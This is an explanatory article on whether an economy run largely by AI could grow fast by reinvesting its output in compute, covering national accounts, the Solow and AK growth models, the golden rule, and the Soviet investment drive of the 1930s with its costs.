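# Could an AI economy grow by reinvesting its output in compute instead of consuming it?

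## What does it mean to grow by reinvesting output instead of consuming it?

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output of goods and services from year to year. People can consume that output, or they can use it to make things that help them produce more later, such as machines, factories, roads and software. Economists call the second use investment, and the things it accumulates capital. Every economy does some of both, but an economy grows by reinvestment when putting its own output back into capital accounts for most of the later rise in output. Reinvesting more of the output leaves a smaller share for people to consume.

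If computers and robots running artificial intelligence (AI) did most of the work, an economy could put most of its output into more computers and robots, which would then make still more. Judging whether such an economy could grow very fast, and for how long, requires a few ideas from national accounting and growth theory.

### How output divides

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The word "final" keeps statisticians from counting the same thing twice. If a baker buys flour and sells bread, GDP includes only the bread, and the flour is an intermediate good. Four kinds of spending add up to the total:

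GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Household consumption is nearly everything that households buy, including cars and washing machines. The definition in Macrotrends' *World Consumer Spending 1970-2025* excludes home purchases, which count as investment.

Investment in this sense means adding to the stock of produced things. Buying shares doesn't count, because it only moves existing assets from one owner to another. The definition in the World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* covers produced assets, inventories and valuables, so it includes unsold cars on a dealer's lot as well as machine tools. A country can therefore have a high investment share (the part of a year's GDP that goes into new capital) made up largely of apartment blocks, which can't be used to build more apartment blocks.

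Government spending includes the pay of teachers and soldiers, and in the US accounts also public roads and buildings. Net exports are exports minus imports. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, calls imports "a subtraction" in the sum. They are subtracted because the other three items already include foreign goods. Suppose an American company buys $10 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 million, imports rise by $10 million, and American GDP does not change until the company uses the servers to produce something.

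Growth figures normally exclude price rises, and this can make a large difference. In the same release, BEA put US growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars but 1.5% in real terms (after removing inflation). BEA later raised the real figure to 2.2% (*GDP Price Index*, 2026).

The current investment figures for the United States and the world come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and the figure for China comes from the data company CEIC's *China Investment*. The household consumption figure for the United States comes from YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which repeats Bureau of Economic Analysis data, and the one for China comes from the consultancy PwC's *China Economic Quarterly* (2025). The world consumption figure is Macrotrends' total for household spending divided by the IMF's total for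 world output, and is a few years old.

| | Investment, share of GDP | Household consumption, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.4% in 2025 (IMF) | 68.2% in September 2025 (YCharts) |
| China | 40.5% in 2024 (CEIC) | about 40% in 2025 (PwC) |
| World | 25.8% in 2025 (IMF) | about 55% in 2022 (Macrotrends, IMF) |

Government consumption and net exports make up the rest. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a lower US investment share of 17.7% for 2025 in *Shares of gross domestic product*. That figure covers only private investment, while the IMF's also includes government investment.

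China's numbers are less certain. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimated that the country's real output grew by 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025, about half the official rate of 5.2% for the first three quarters, and found the widest gap in the investment figures. Official spending on fixed assets fell by 11% between July and November from a year earlier, while the investment component of official GDP was still adding to growth in the third quarter. China's investment share may well be lower than the official one, but it would take a very large error to bring it down to the American level.

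Investment has to come out of saving, which is the income that households, firms and governments do not consume. A single country can invest more than it saves for a while by borrowing abroad. According to the IMF, the United States saved 16.8% of GDP in 2025 and invested 21.4%, with foreigners financing most of the difference, while the developing economies of Asia saved 38.9% and invested 36.3%. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so it can invest 60% of its output only if it leaves that 60% unconsumed.

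### Capital and what limits it

Depreciation is the capital that a country or firm loses each year because it wears out or newer equipment makes it obsolete. A company with 1,000 servers that each last five years must replace 200 a year. If it buys 300, its gross investment is 300 servers and its net investment is 100. The next year it owns 1,100 servers and must replace 220, so buying another 300 adds only 80. Every investment share in the table is gross. A country that builds roads, which last for decades, keeps far more of its gross investment than one that builds data centres full of chips.

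Even capital that never wore out could run into diminishing returns, which means that each added machine raises output by less when the other inputs stay fixed. If a delivery firm has ten drivers and eight vans, a ninth van puts an idle driver on the road, and so does a tenth. An eleventh is a spare for when another breaks down, and a twelfth adds almost nothing. The drivers are the fixed factor, because buying vans does not add drivers. In a whole economy, the fixed factors are usually taken to be land, ores and human labour.

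The firm could hire more drivers. This takes little output from the rest of the economy if there is surplus labour, meaning workers who add little where they are. If ten people work a family farm and eight could bring in the same harvest, two can leave to drive vans without reducing the farm's output. Once all the spare farmhands have left, hiring another driver reduces output somewhere else.

A better way of planning routes might let the same ten drivers and ten vans deliver 5% more parcels. Economists call such gains total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. They calculate it by subtraction. Suppose an economy's output grew by 5%, its capital by 6% and its labour by 1.5%, and a third of income goes to owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Capital then contributed a third of 6%, or 2 points, and labour contributed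 two thirds of 1.5%, or 1 point. The remaining 2 points are TFP, which also includes any errors in the other figures.

The two thirds in that example is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work. How it changes as machines accumulate depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to that cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machines per worker, so the labour share rises. With an elasticity of 2, they use about 21% more, and the labour share falls even though each worker earns a higher wage.

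If the elasticity is below 1, machines and workers mostly need each other, like vans and drivers, and if it is above 1, machines can largely replace workers, as self-service tills can replace cashiers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, takes the elasticity in today's economies to be no higher than 1. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it will raise the elasticity.

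### Three things that people confuse

A falling consumption share means that households use a smaller part of the year's output. It doesn't necessarily mean that they consume less food, heating or medical care in absolute terms, because total consumption can still rise if output grows fast enough.

Consumption rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the share consumed shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 and consumes 70. Over ten years, its output grows by 20% a year to 619, while the share it consumes falls steadily from 70% to 40%. It then consumes 248, about three and a half times as much as at the start, which is growth of more than 13% a year. If it had kept consuming 70% of its output and grown by 3% a year, it would be consuming 94.

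The timing matters, however. If the first economy had cut its consumption share to 40% overnight, consumption would have dropped from 70 to 40. Even at 20% growth, it would have taken about three years to recover, and at 5% growth more than eleven. People have to decide on such a cut, or have it decided for them, before they know how fast their economy will grow.

Consumption is suppressed when force, policy, low wages or low interest on savings hold it below what households would choose. Suppressed consumption can still grow. Consumption can also be a small share of output without being suppressed, for instance if the owners of a profitable company prefer to put their dividends back into the business.

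In practice, it is hard to tell how much people save by choice and how much because of policy, and China is a good example. Garcia-Macia (2026), writing for the IMF in *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*, blames Chinese consumers' reluctance to spend on a long property slump and a weak social safety net. A family that saves for a hospital bill does so voluntarily, but it would probably spend more if the government offered better health insurance, so its saving is partly a choice and partly a product of policy. A consumption share of 40% can't be used to work out how much each contributes.

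### Why compute counts as capital

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, fits the definition of capital because people have to produce it, it is useful for several years, and it wears out or becomes outdated. A company invests in equipment when it buys servers and in structures when it builds a hall to house them. US business investment in all equipment, including servers, was 5.3% of GDP in 2025, up from 5.0% in 2021, according to FRED's *Shares of Gross Domestic Product*.

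National accounts classify the service that the chips provide according to who buys it. A household's subscription to a chatbot is consumption. A law firm's subscription is an intermediate good, like the baker's flour, and enters GDP only through the legal work that the firm sells. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal essay from July 2025, argues that AI's own use of goods and services, which statisticians class as investment or intermediate goods, could replace human consumption and sustain long-run growth. It explains past slumps after heavy investment by saying that "investment stops when it no longer generates returns". That seems right, but the essay doesn't estimate when the returns would run out.

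Compute could differ from a van because it might also supply the driver. An ordinary machine needs somebody to run it, so a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people. If an AI system can do a person's job, buying the chips to run it is much like hiring. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to a rise in population, for example through immigration. Unlike immigrants, though, robots can be built from the economy's own output. Trammell and Korinek point out that capital accumulates out of output and labour does not, so an economy that produces twice as much can build twice as many machines but does not thereby get twice as many people.

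The extreme case is self-reproducing capital, meaning machines that can make more machines without a growing input of human work. A robot that assembles other robots does not qualify if human miners dig the ore and human electricians wire the factory, because their labour would then limit growth. Enough of the production chain has to be automated that human labour no longer limits how fast output can grow. Data centres are still some way from that, since builders, electricians and chip-plant technicians do much of the work that goes into them.

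### The question and its two thresholds

How fast could an economy grow, and for how long, if AI did most of the work and most output went into chips, data centres, power plants and robots, with people consuming only a small share?

One threshold is explosive growth, which in this literature usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more. The IMF puts world growth in 2025 at 3.4%. Output doubles in about 21 years at that rate, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. The restriction to world output matters because small countries have already passed 30%. Guyana's output grew by 63.3% in 2022 and 43.8% in 2024, by the IMF's figures, as its new offshore oil fields came into production. Guyana could grow that fast because the rest of the world sold it the rigs and bought the oil.

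The other threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Trammell and Korinek use the term more narrowly, for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. AI could be transformative without making growth explosive. If it raised world growth to 10% a year, output would double about every seven years and daily life would change radically within a generation, but growth would still be well below the 30% standard for explosive growth.

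We can't answer the question from investment shares alone. China invested 40.5% of GDP in 2024 and grew by 5.0% in 2025, according to official figures, while the United States invested 21.4% in 2025 and grew by 2.1%. A higher share may help, but both growth rates are far below 30%, and the two countries differ in much besides investment. Past investment drives are a better test of what a high share can do while people still do the work, but they can't show what happens once machines do it.

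To judge whether an AI economy could grow this way, it would help to know whether the profit on an added data centre holds up as more are built, and whether the hours of human work that go into a new chip plant or power station are falling. It would also help to know how many hours those projects still take, and whether estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rise above 1 in the industries that use AI most. A fall in labour's share of income would also be consistent with this kind of growth, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share also falls when a few firms gain the power to charge higher prices, even if machines replace no workers.

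## When does reinvested output keep raising growth, and when does it run out?

An economy that keeps investing can run out of workers, just as a delivery firm that keeps buying vans eventually runs out of drivers. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) developed this idea into the model that most later growth theory starts from. In it, capital and labour together produce output, and people invest a constant share of that output in new capital every year. Because of diminishing returns, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while depreciation grows in proportion to the capital stock. Eventually all of a year's investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and the stock stops growing.

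### Growth while people do the work

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 300, about the ratio that Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) give for the United States in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*. Population and technology stay the same, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and capital earns a third of national income. If the economy invests 15% of its output, it buys 15 of new capital and loses 15 of old, so capital and output stay the same.

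Suppose an economy with output of 100 and capital of 300 doubles the share of output it invests from 15% to 30%. In the first year it buys 30 of new capital and loses 15 to wear, so its capital rises by 5%, to 315. When capital earns a third of income, 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%, so output rises by about 1.6%. The next year it loses 15.75 to wear, and capital grows a little more slowly. After two decades output is growing by about 0.6% a year, and after five decades by less than 0.2%.

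The economy comes to rest when investment only just covers wear:

sY = δK

Capital stops growing when investment equals the capital that wears out, or sY = δK, where s is the investment share, Y is output, δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year and K is the capital stock. Rearranged, K/Y = s/δ, so capital settles at three years' worth of output with an investment share of 15% and six with 30%. Output also rises when the share goes from 15% to 30%, so capital has to grow almost threefold, to 849, to reach six years' worth. Output is then 141, and the economy invests 42 each year, which matches the 42 that wears out.

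Long-run output is proportional to the investment share raised to the power α/(1 − α), where α (alpha) is capital's share of income. If capital's share is one third, that power is one half, so doubling the investment share produces a permanent, one-time increase in output of about 41% (the square root of 2 is about 1.41).

Real economies keep growing because their populations grow and their technology improves. In the Solow model, investing a larger share of output doesn't change that long-run growth rate. It raises growth temporarily, until the economy reaches a path with higher output. In the example, that path is 41% higher, and the extra growth averages about 0.6 percentage points a year over the first fifty years.

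Doubling the investment share also lowers consumption for about 19 years. Consumption falls from 85 to 70 at first, then climbs back to 85 and ends up at 99.

These results are sensitive to capital's share of income. The table below changes only that share in the example. Its last column shows how long the ratio of capital to output takes to get halfway to its new level.

| Capital's share of income | Long-run output after the investment share doubles | Years to get halfway |
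|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.4 times as high | 21 |
| 50% | 2 times | 28 |
| 59% | 2.7 times | 34 |
| 80% | 16 times | 69 |
| 95% | about 520,000 times | 277 |

With a larger capital share, diminishing returns set in more slowly, so the gain is larger and the extra growth lasts longer.

The 59% in the table comes from Mankiw and colleagues, who compared incomes in 75 countries in 1985 with their investment and population growth since 1960. Investment had a much larger effect on income than a capital share of one third would predict, and a share of 59% fitted the data best. They attributed this to human capital, the skills that people acquire by giving up time and income to study. Richer countries invest more in both schooling and machines, so a comparison that leaves out schooling attributes its effect to machines. In a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Mankiw (1992)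 counted both kinds of capital, got a combined share of about 80%, and concluded that high saving can bring high growth for many decades.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the sixteenfold gain at 80%. First, a country would have to double its investment in schooling as well as in machines to get it. Second, the cross-country estimates assume that a country's investment share is unrelated to whatever else makes it productive. If well-run countries both invest more and produce more from the same capital, the estimates overstate the effect of investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI could change the world, puts capital's share of earnings at only about a quarter and attributes most of the modern rise in incomes to greater efficiency.

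### How much investment is too much

An economy can also invest so much that it consumes less for ever. In the same example, with a capital share of one third, the long-run figures are:

| Investment share | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 85 |
| 30% | 141 | 99.0 |
| 33% | 149 | 99.4 |
| 45% | 173 | 95 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 |

Consumption is highest when an economy invests one third of its output. Beyond that point, maintaining and replacing an extra machine uses more output than the machine adds. The economy that invests 60% produces twice as much as the one that invests 15%, but its people consume less.

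Economists call the share of output saved that gives the highest lasting consumption the golden rule. Edmund Phelps worked it out in the 1960s. When he won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2006, the prize committee summarized it as a rule of thumb that saving should equal capital's share of national income. An economy that stays above the golden rule for ever wastes output, because its people could run down some of the capital and consume more both now and in every later year. Ray states the formal version, which Phelps conjectured and Tjalling Koopmans proved, in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*.

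The choice is harder for an economy below the golden rule, because investing more means consuming less for a while. The people who consume less in the first two decades may not be the ones who benefit later.

### When machines do all the work

Suppose now that machines can do every job, including building, running and repairing other machines. An economy with twice as many machines then produces twice as much, because it no longer needs workers to go with them. Output is proportional to capital:

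Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model, where A is the output one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. If A is 0.5, a machine takes two years to produce its own value.

Take an economy with capital of 200 and A = 0.5, so that it produces 100, and let 10% of its capital wear out each year. If it invests 22, it replaces the 20 that wore out and adds 2. The next year it has 202 of capital and produces 101, which is growth of 1%. If it invests 45, it adds 25, and output rises to 112.5. In general:

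g = sA − δ

where g is the growth rate. Unlike in the Solow model, growth does not fade, because the added machines are as productive as the first ones. As long as the economy keeps investing the same share, it keeps growing at the same rate.

| Investment share | Growth a year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | never |
| 22% | 1% | 70 |
| 45% | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| 56% | 18% | 4.2 |
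| 80% | 30% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 40% | 2.1 |

Investing 20% of output only keeps the capital stock from shrinking, so growth depends on how far the investment share exceeds 20%. Roughly doubling the share, from 22% to 45%, therefore multiplies growth more than twelvefold.

At the world's 2025 investment share of 25.8%, this fully automated economy would grow by 2.9% a year, more slowly than the actual world economy grew that year. With these numbers, full automation brings fast growth only if people also invest much more of what the machines produce. To reach the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth, they would have to invest 80% of output.

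### How much would people choose to invest?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out what share people would choose. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task that people can do.) Their model has a single household that stands for everyone, owns all the capital and decides each year how much to consume. Once machines can do everything, the household's best plan makes consumption and output grow at the rate

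g = (A − ρ − δ)/η

ρ (rho) is the household's impatience, or how much less it cares about consumption a year from now than about consumption today. Korinek and Suh set it at 4% a year. η (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the household gets richer. They set it at 2, so when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by 2%. With A = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, growth is 18% a year.

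A unit that the household invests instead of consuming produces 0.5 over the next year and loses 0.10 to wear, a net return of 40%. Impatience takes off 4 points, leaving 36. The household therefore gains by investing more for as long as an extra unit next year is worth less than 36% below an extra unit today. If consumption grows by 18% a year, the value of an extra unit falls by twice that, 36%, and the household has no reason to shift consumption either way. (The formula treats time as continuous, so the yearly figures are approximate.)

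To grow by 18%, the household has to add 18% to the capital stock and replace the 10% that wears out, for a total investment of 28% of the stock. Since capital is worth two years' output, that is 56% of output.

In this model, the household chooses to cut its consumption share because the return on saving is so high. If the economy that produces 100 moves from an investment share of 22% to one of 56%, consumption drops at once from 78 to 44. Consumption passes its old path in the fourth year and reaches about 230 after ten years, against 86 if nothing had changed.

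The 56% share depends a lot on η. If η were 1, the household would invest 92% of output and the economy would grow by 36% a year. If η were 3, it would invest 44% and the economy would grow by 12%. But the share hardly depends on how productive the machines are. With Korinek and Suh's other values, raising A from 0.25 to 1 would lower the share from 62% to 53%, while growth would rise from 5.5% to 43%. Better machines raise the return on saving, but they also make the household richer, so it wants to consume more now, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

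Assuming a single household that owns everything is a large simplification, because real savers differ in what they own and how much they reinvest. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) therefore distinguish machines that can copy themselves from machines whose income generates enough saving to pay for the copying.

### Why the golden rule stops working

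The golden rule is the investment share that gives the highest lasting consumption, ignoring impatience. The AK economy has no such share below 100%, because any higher share below 100% eventually gives more consumption in every later year. With A = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, consumption with a 75% investment share overtakes consumption with a 56% share after about seven years. A 90% share takes 16 years to overtake 75%, and a 99% share takes 70 years to overtake 90%.

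The rule of thumb that the saving rate should equal capital's share of income gives the same result. When machines do all the work, the owners of capital get all the income, so the saving rate would be 100%. People would build machines forever and consume nothing. *Golden Rule in Growth Models*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the conditions under which Phelps showed that a golden rule exists. One is that production needs some labour, and full automation violates that condition.

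In an ordinary economy, the golden rule can be used to tell when investment is too high. It can't be used that way in an AK economy, where how much to invest depends on how much people today are willing to give up for people in the future.

### What Trammell and Korinek conclude about self-reproducing capital

Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* finds that growth models give largely the same result for self-reproducing capital. If machines can replace workers throughout production, growth speeds up dramatically and labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if AI does not speed up research.

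If technology, A, also improves, each generation of machines copies itself faster than the last, so the growth rate rises instead of settling at a steady level. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result. In its model, production generates the data that trains AI, which makes capital more productive, so growth becomes explosive even without separate research.

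Trammell and Korinek show that as people get richer, their saving cannot fall fast enough to bring growth back down while A keeps rising, provided that η stays bounded. Saving could fall that fast if people eventually had so much that more consumption was worth almost nothing to them.

Scarce natural resources are a more serious objection. Solow's model leaves them out, and he wrote that scarce land would make it "more Ricardian". The economist David Ricardo had argued that limited farmland would eventually end growth. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model and find that growth stops even with full automation, because each new machine has fewer minerals to work with.

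How soon growth runs out depends on the share of income that goes to resource owners. Suppose 5% of income in the AK economy with a 56% investment share goes to a resource in fixed supply. Output growth starts at 17% a year and is still above 9% after fifty years, when output is nearly 600 times its initial level. If the resource earns 10% of income, growth after fifty years is about 6%, and output is about 120 times its initial level.

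Trammell and Korinek put the resource share below 5% today and see little sign that it is rising. They find that growth need not stop at all if technological progress is steady. If TFP grows by 1% a year and the population is constant, an economy with a capital share of one third grows by 1.5% a year in the long run, while one with a capital share of 95% grows by 20%. They accept that the result would change if production required some resource that nothing could replace. That resource would eventually limit output, however many machines there were.

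### How much depends on full automation

Capital can drive growth by itself only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for people. This depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is 0.5 and capital earns 40% of income, even an unlimited supply of machines could raise output by no more than two thirds, because there would be too few people to work with them. If the elasticity is above 1, output has no such limit, and each extra machine always adds at least some minimum amount of output.

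That floor can still be too low to sustain growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, puts capital at 3.5 times annual output and depreciation at 5% a year. If the elasticity rose to 2 from that starting point, with capital earning 40% of income and nothing else changing, the output of an extra dollar of capital would fall towards about 4.6 cents a year as machines accumulated. That is less than the 5 cents it loses to wear, so growth would eventually stop even if people invested everything.

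Even if capital could perfectly substitute for labor, an economy that consumed nothing could grow by at most about 6.5% a year at today's productivity. An extra dollar of capital now produces about 11.5 cents a year, or 6.5 cents after subtracting wear.

Fast growth therefore needs machines that are much more productive as well as better at replacing people. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation itself provides the extra productivity. Capital at first earns only about 14 cents a year on the dollar, because machines can do only some tasks and depend on people for the rest. When machines can do every task, the return rises to 50 cents. If that is right, the last tasks to be automated could matter a great deal, since they limit what all the other machines can produce.

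The economy can behave like the AK model for a while before machines take over the last task. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks, and one unit of capital does the work of one person. With fewer than nine units of capital per worker, the tasks only people can do don't occupy everyone, so some people work alongside machines on the other 90%. Another unit of capital is then as useful as another worker. Past nine units, labour becomes scarce and returns to capital diminish. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation produces AK-like growth until labour becomes scarce again after about nine years.

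It might also be enough to automate only the industries that make machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines without human labor, while people still help produce food, medical care and everything else that households buy. The machine stock can then grow without limit. If capital earned a third of income in the consumer industries and the number of machines grew by 18% a year, consumption would grow by about 6% a year. But this works only in the borderline case where the elasticity of substitution in the consumer industries is exactly 1. If it is lower, the supply of labor limits how much households can consume, and adding more machines eventually does little to raise consumption.

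Growth is lower if only some tasks are automated. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) puts it at 12.1% instead of 18% when machines take over three quarters of the work that people do now.

Trammell and Korinek found little sign that this had begun when they last revised their working paper in September 2025. Growth was not speeding up, and the supply chains for robots and computers did not yet appear to be automated.

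### Nobody knows how productive an automated economy would be

The 18% growth rate depends above all on A, and A = 0.5 is an assumption. Korinek and Suh describe this value as standard in the literature, but nobody has been able to observe it because no economy has ever run without human work. Latham-Proença, who uses 18% as the benchmark for a calculator of how AI would affect poor countries, says he has no credible estimate of A. An estimate would have to cover robots, data centres, power stations, factories and mines, and all the machinery needed to reproduce them. He notes that growth could also reach 18% with an investment share of only 25% if A were 0.92 and capital wore out at 5% a year.

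Today's economy gives only a rough guide to A, the output produced per unit of capital. Capital is worth about 3.5 years' output, so each unit produces about 0.29 units of output a year, with a great deal of human help. In an automated economy, some capital would have to do the work people do now, which would lower A. Better and cheaper machines would raise it. If A stayed at 0.29 and depreciation at 5%, Korinek and Suh's household would invest about 52% of output, and the economy would grow by about 10% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but only a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

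At their 10% depreciation rate, explosive growth would need an A of about 0.74 if people invested the share of output the model's household would choose, which is 54% at that productivity. Machines would then produce their own value in about 16 months. If people kept investing only 25.8% of output, as the world does now, A would have to be about 1.55, and machines would have to produce their own value in less than eight months. Compute wears out faster than most other capital, so an economy that relied heavily on chips would need an even higher A.

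## What did the Soviet investment drive achieve, and why did it stall?

In the 1920s Grigory Feldman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, worked out what happens when an economy uses its machines to make more machines instead of consumer goods. From 1928 the Soviet government adopted a very similar strategy, although historians disagree about whether it was following Feldman. Apart from the war decade of the 1940s, the economy grew by more than 5% a year until about 1970. Growth then slowed, even though the country invested a larger share of its output than before.

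### Feldman's model

Feldman divided the economy into two sectors. One makes producer goods, such as machines and factory buildings, and the other makes consumer goods. The output of each sector depends only on its own capital. Planners can install new machines in either sector, and the share that they send back into machine-making, e, determines how fast that sector grows:

g = eB − δ

B is what one unit of capital in machine-making produces in a year, and δ is again depreciation. This is the growth formula of the AK model, g = sA − δ, applied to one sector instead of the whole economy.

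Soviet figures for 1928 show how much e, the share of new producer goods that planners send back into machine-making, matters. *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development* (Allen, 1997) puts the producer goods sector's capital at 9.7 billion roubles and its output that year at 12.0 billion. The rest of the economy outside farming had 126.5 billion roubles of capital, and about 1.5% of all capital wore out each year. If e is 7%, both sectors in Feldman's model grow by about 7% a year. If e is 23%, machine-making grows by 27% a year. The consumer sector then gets 9.3 billion roubles' worth of new equipment in the first year instead of 11.2 billion, but after three years it has as much capital as it would have had with the lower e, and from then on it has more.

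The Soviet Union never came near 27%. Feldman's model assumes that there are always enough workers to run the new machines, and that no producer goods go to the army or the farms. Allen therefore added workers, farms, consumer markets and military spending to the model, and used it to study which Soviet policies had mattered.

### Where the capital came from

In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen (2001) attributes the growth before 1970 mainly to rapid capital accumulation. The share of producer goods that went back into making producer goods rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. Investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s.

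Allen's simulations separate this emphasis on heavy industry from two other policies, the soft budget and collectivisation. Under the soft budget, the state gave factories output targets and the bank credit to meet them, so managers kept hiring even when an extra worker produced less than the wage. A firm that had to cover its own costs, known as a hard budget, would have stopped hiring sooner. Under collectivisation, the state forced peasants into collective farms and took much of the harvest at low prices. Under the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, peasants had farmed their own plots and sold their crops in markets.

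The table gives the simulated results for 1939 in billions of 1937 roubles. The GDP figures come from Allen's later summary in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*.

| | Capital outside farming | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 1928 | 136.3 | 200.9 |
| 7% goes back into producer goods, hard budgets, private farms | 162.9 | 240.6 |
| 23%, hard budgets, private farms | 258.7 | 290.3 |
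| 23%, soft budgets, private farms | 318.0 | 348.3 |
| 23%, soft budgets, collective farms | 343.9 | 364.6 |
| Actual, 1939 | 344.7 | 344.9 |

Raising the share from 7% to 23% made the largest difference. It increased capital by about 59% compared with the economy that kept the share at 7%. Allen calls it a jump of 90% because he measures it against the capital stock of 1928. Soft budgets add another 23% to capital, and collectivisation another 8%. For GDP, the three gains are 21%, 20% and 5%, respectively.

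The simulated capital stock almost exactly matches the real one, but the match depends on the 23% share. Allen's 1997 version of the model used 16%, the average for 1929 to 1934. With a share of 17%, the later version gives a capital stock of 281.1 billion roubles, 18% below the real one. The GDP figures fit less well. The last simulation, which is meant to describe what happened, overestimates GDP by about 20 billion roubles, more than the 16 billion that collectivisation supposedly added. The 1997 model also assumes that productivity rises as capital accumulates, so any improvement with another cause would count as a result of investment.

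Mark Harrison, an economic historian of the Soviet Union, doubts that soft budgets and private farms could have coexisted. In a 2004 review that the blog Nintil reproduces in part, he points out that industrial budgets were already softening in the late 1920s. Factories produced too little for peasants to buy, so peasants sold less food. Higher food prices made the shortage worse, because peasants could then buy the few goods available by selling even less. If Harrison is right, the government would have had to give up either its control of industry or the free market in food.

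### The workers who ran the new machines

The Soviet Union could add machines quickly in the 1930s without running into diminishing returns because it had surplus labour. In 1928 farming employed 87% of its workers but produced only 48% of its GDP, according to *New Russian Economic History*, a survey of recent research by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2022). The average worker outside farming therefore produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. Zhuravskaya and colleagues calculate that moving 10% of the workforce out of farming would have raised GDP by 34% if output per worker in each sector had stayed the same.

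That condition is hard to meet. A peasant who moves to a factory with no spare machines doesn't produce seven times as much, so the country needed new equipment for the people it moved. While it still had people to move, it had workers to run that equipment. Between 1928 and 1940, employment grew by 3.3% a year and capital by 9.0%. Allen compared Russian farms with farms in similar parts of North America and concluded that Russia had too many farm workers even for its traditional methods.

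It is harder to say whether other policies would have done better. Output per head in 1928 had not fully recovered from world war, revolution and civil war, so part of the growth that followed was recovery. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Anton Cheremukhin and others in which Stalin's industrialisation did no better than if the trend under the tsars had continued. The move from farms to factories raised output, as Allen says, but productivity fell about 10% short of the old trend in farming and 7% short in manufacturing. Since GDP was similar and investment was much higher, people consumed less than they would have on the old trend.

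Allen replies that he sees little reason to think the old trend would have lasted, because it relied on high wheat prices, which collapsed between the wars. Of the countries about as poor as the Soviet Union in 1928, only Japan grew faster up to 1970.

### What households gave up

Household consumption fell from four fifths of national spending in 1913 to just over half in 1940 (Harrison 2016, *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*). Output per head rose by half over the same period, so consumption per head was about the same in 1940 as in 1913.

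Most of the dispute is about the years after 1928. In 1961 the economist Abram Bergson estimated that private consumption per person fell slightly between 1928 and 1940. Allen, using farm and factory output figures that Bergson did not have, finds that it rose by about a quarter by the late 1930s.

Allen agrees that real wages fell in most urban jobs, but average consumption could still rise because so many people moved from the country to the city. Suppose a villager consumes 100 and a factory worker 200, and the factory worker's consumption then drops to 180. Existing factory workers are worse off, but a villager who takes a factory job gains 80. Allen finds that most of the increase in consumption went to people who made this move.

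Judging by later research, the increase was probably smaller than the quarter Allen estimated. Allen calculated food consumption from harvests, but Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that historians who used Soviet surveys of household budgets found some decline in calories per person between the wars. The historian Michael Ellman objected that Allen made no allowance for food that rotted or went to waste, which may have been a larger share of the harvest in the late 1930s than a decade earlier. Even Allen's figure is modest for a period in which total output rose by 72%.

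The drive caused enormous suffering. Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33, which followed collectivisation, range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Allen estimates that the country had about 2,020 calories per person per day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929, when there was no famine, and concludes that people starved because of how the state distributed the food. The state also deported about 2.5 million kulaks (its term for better-off peasants), some of them in the 1940s. At least 1.6 million prisoners died in the labour camps between 1930 and 1953. Under laws of 1940 and 1941 and wartime decrees, courts sentenced 13 million people to fines or compulsory labour for offences such as missing work.

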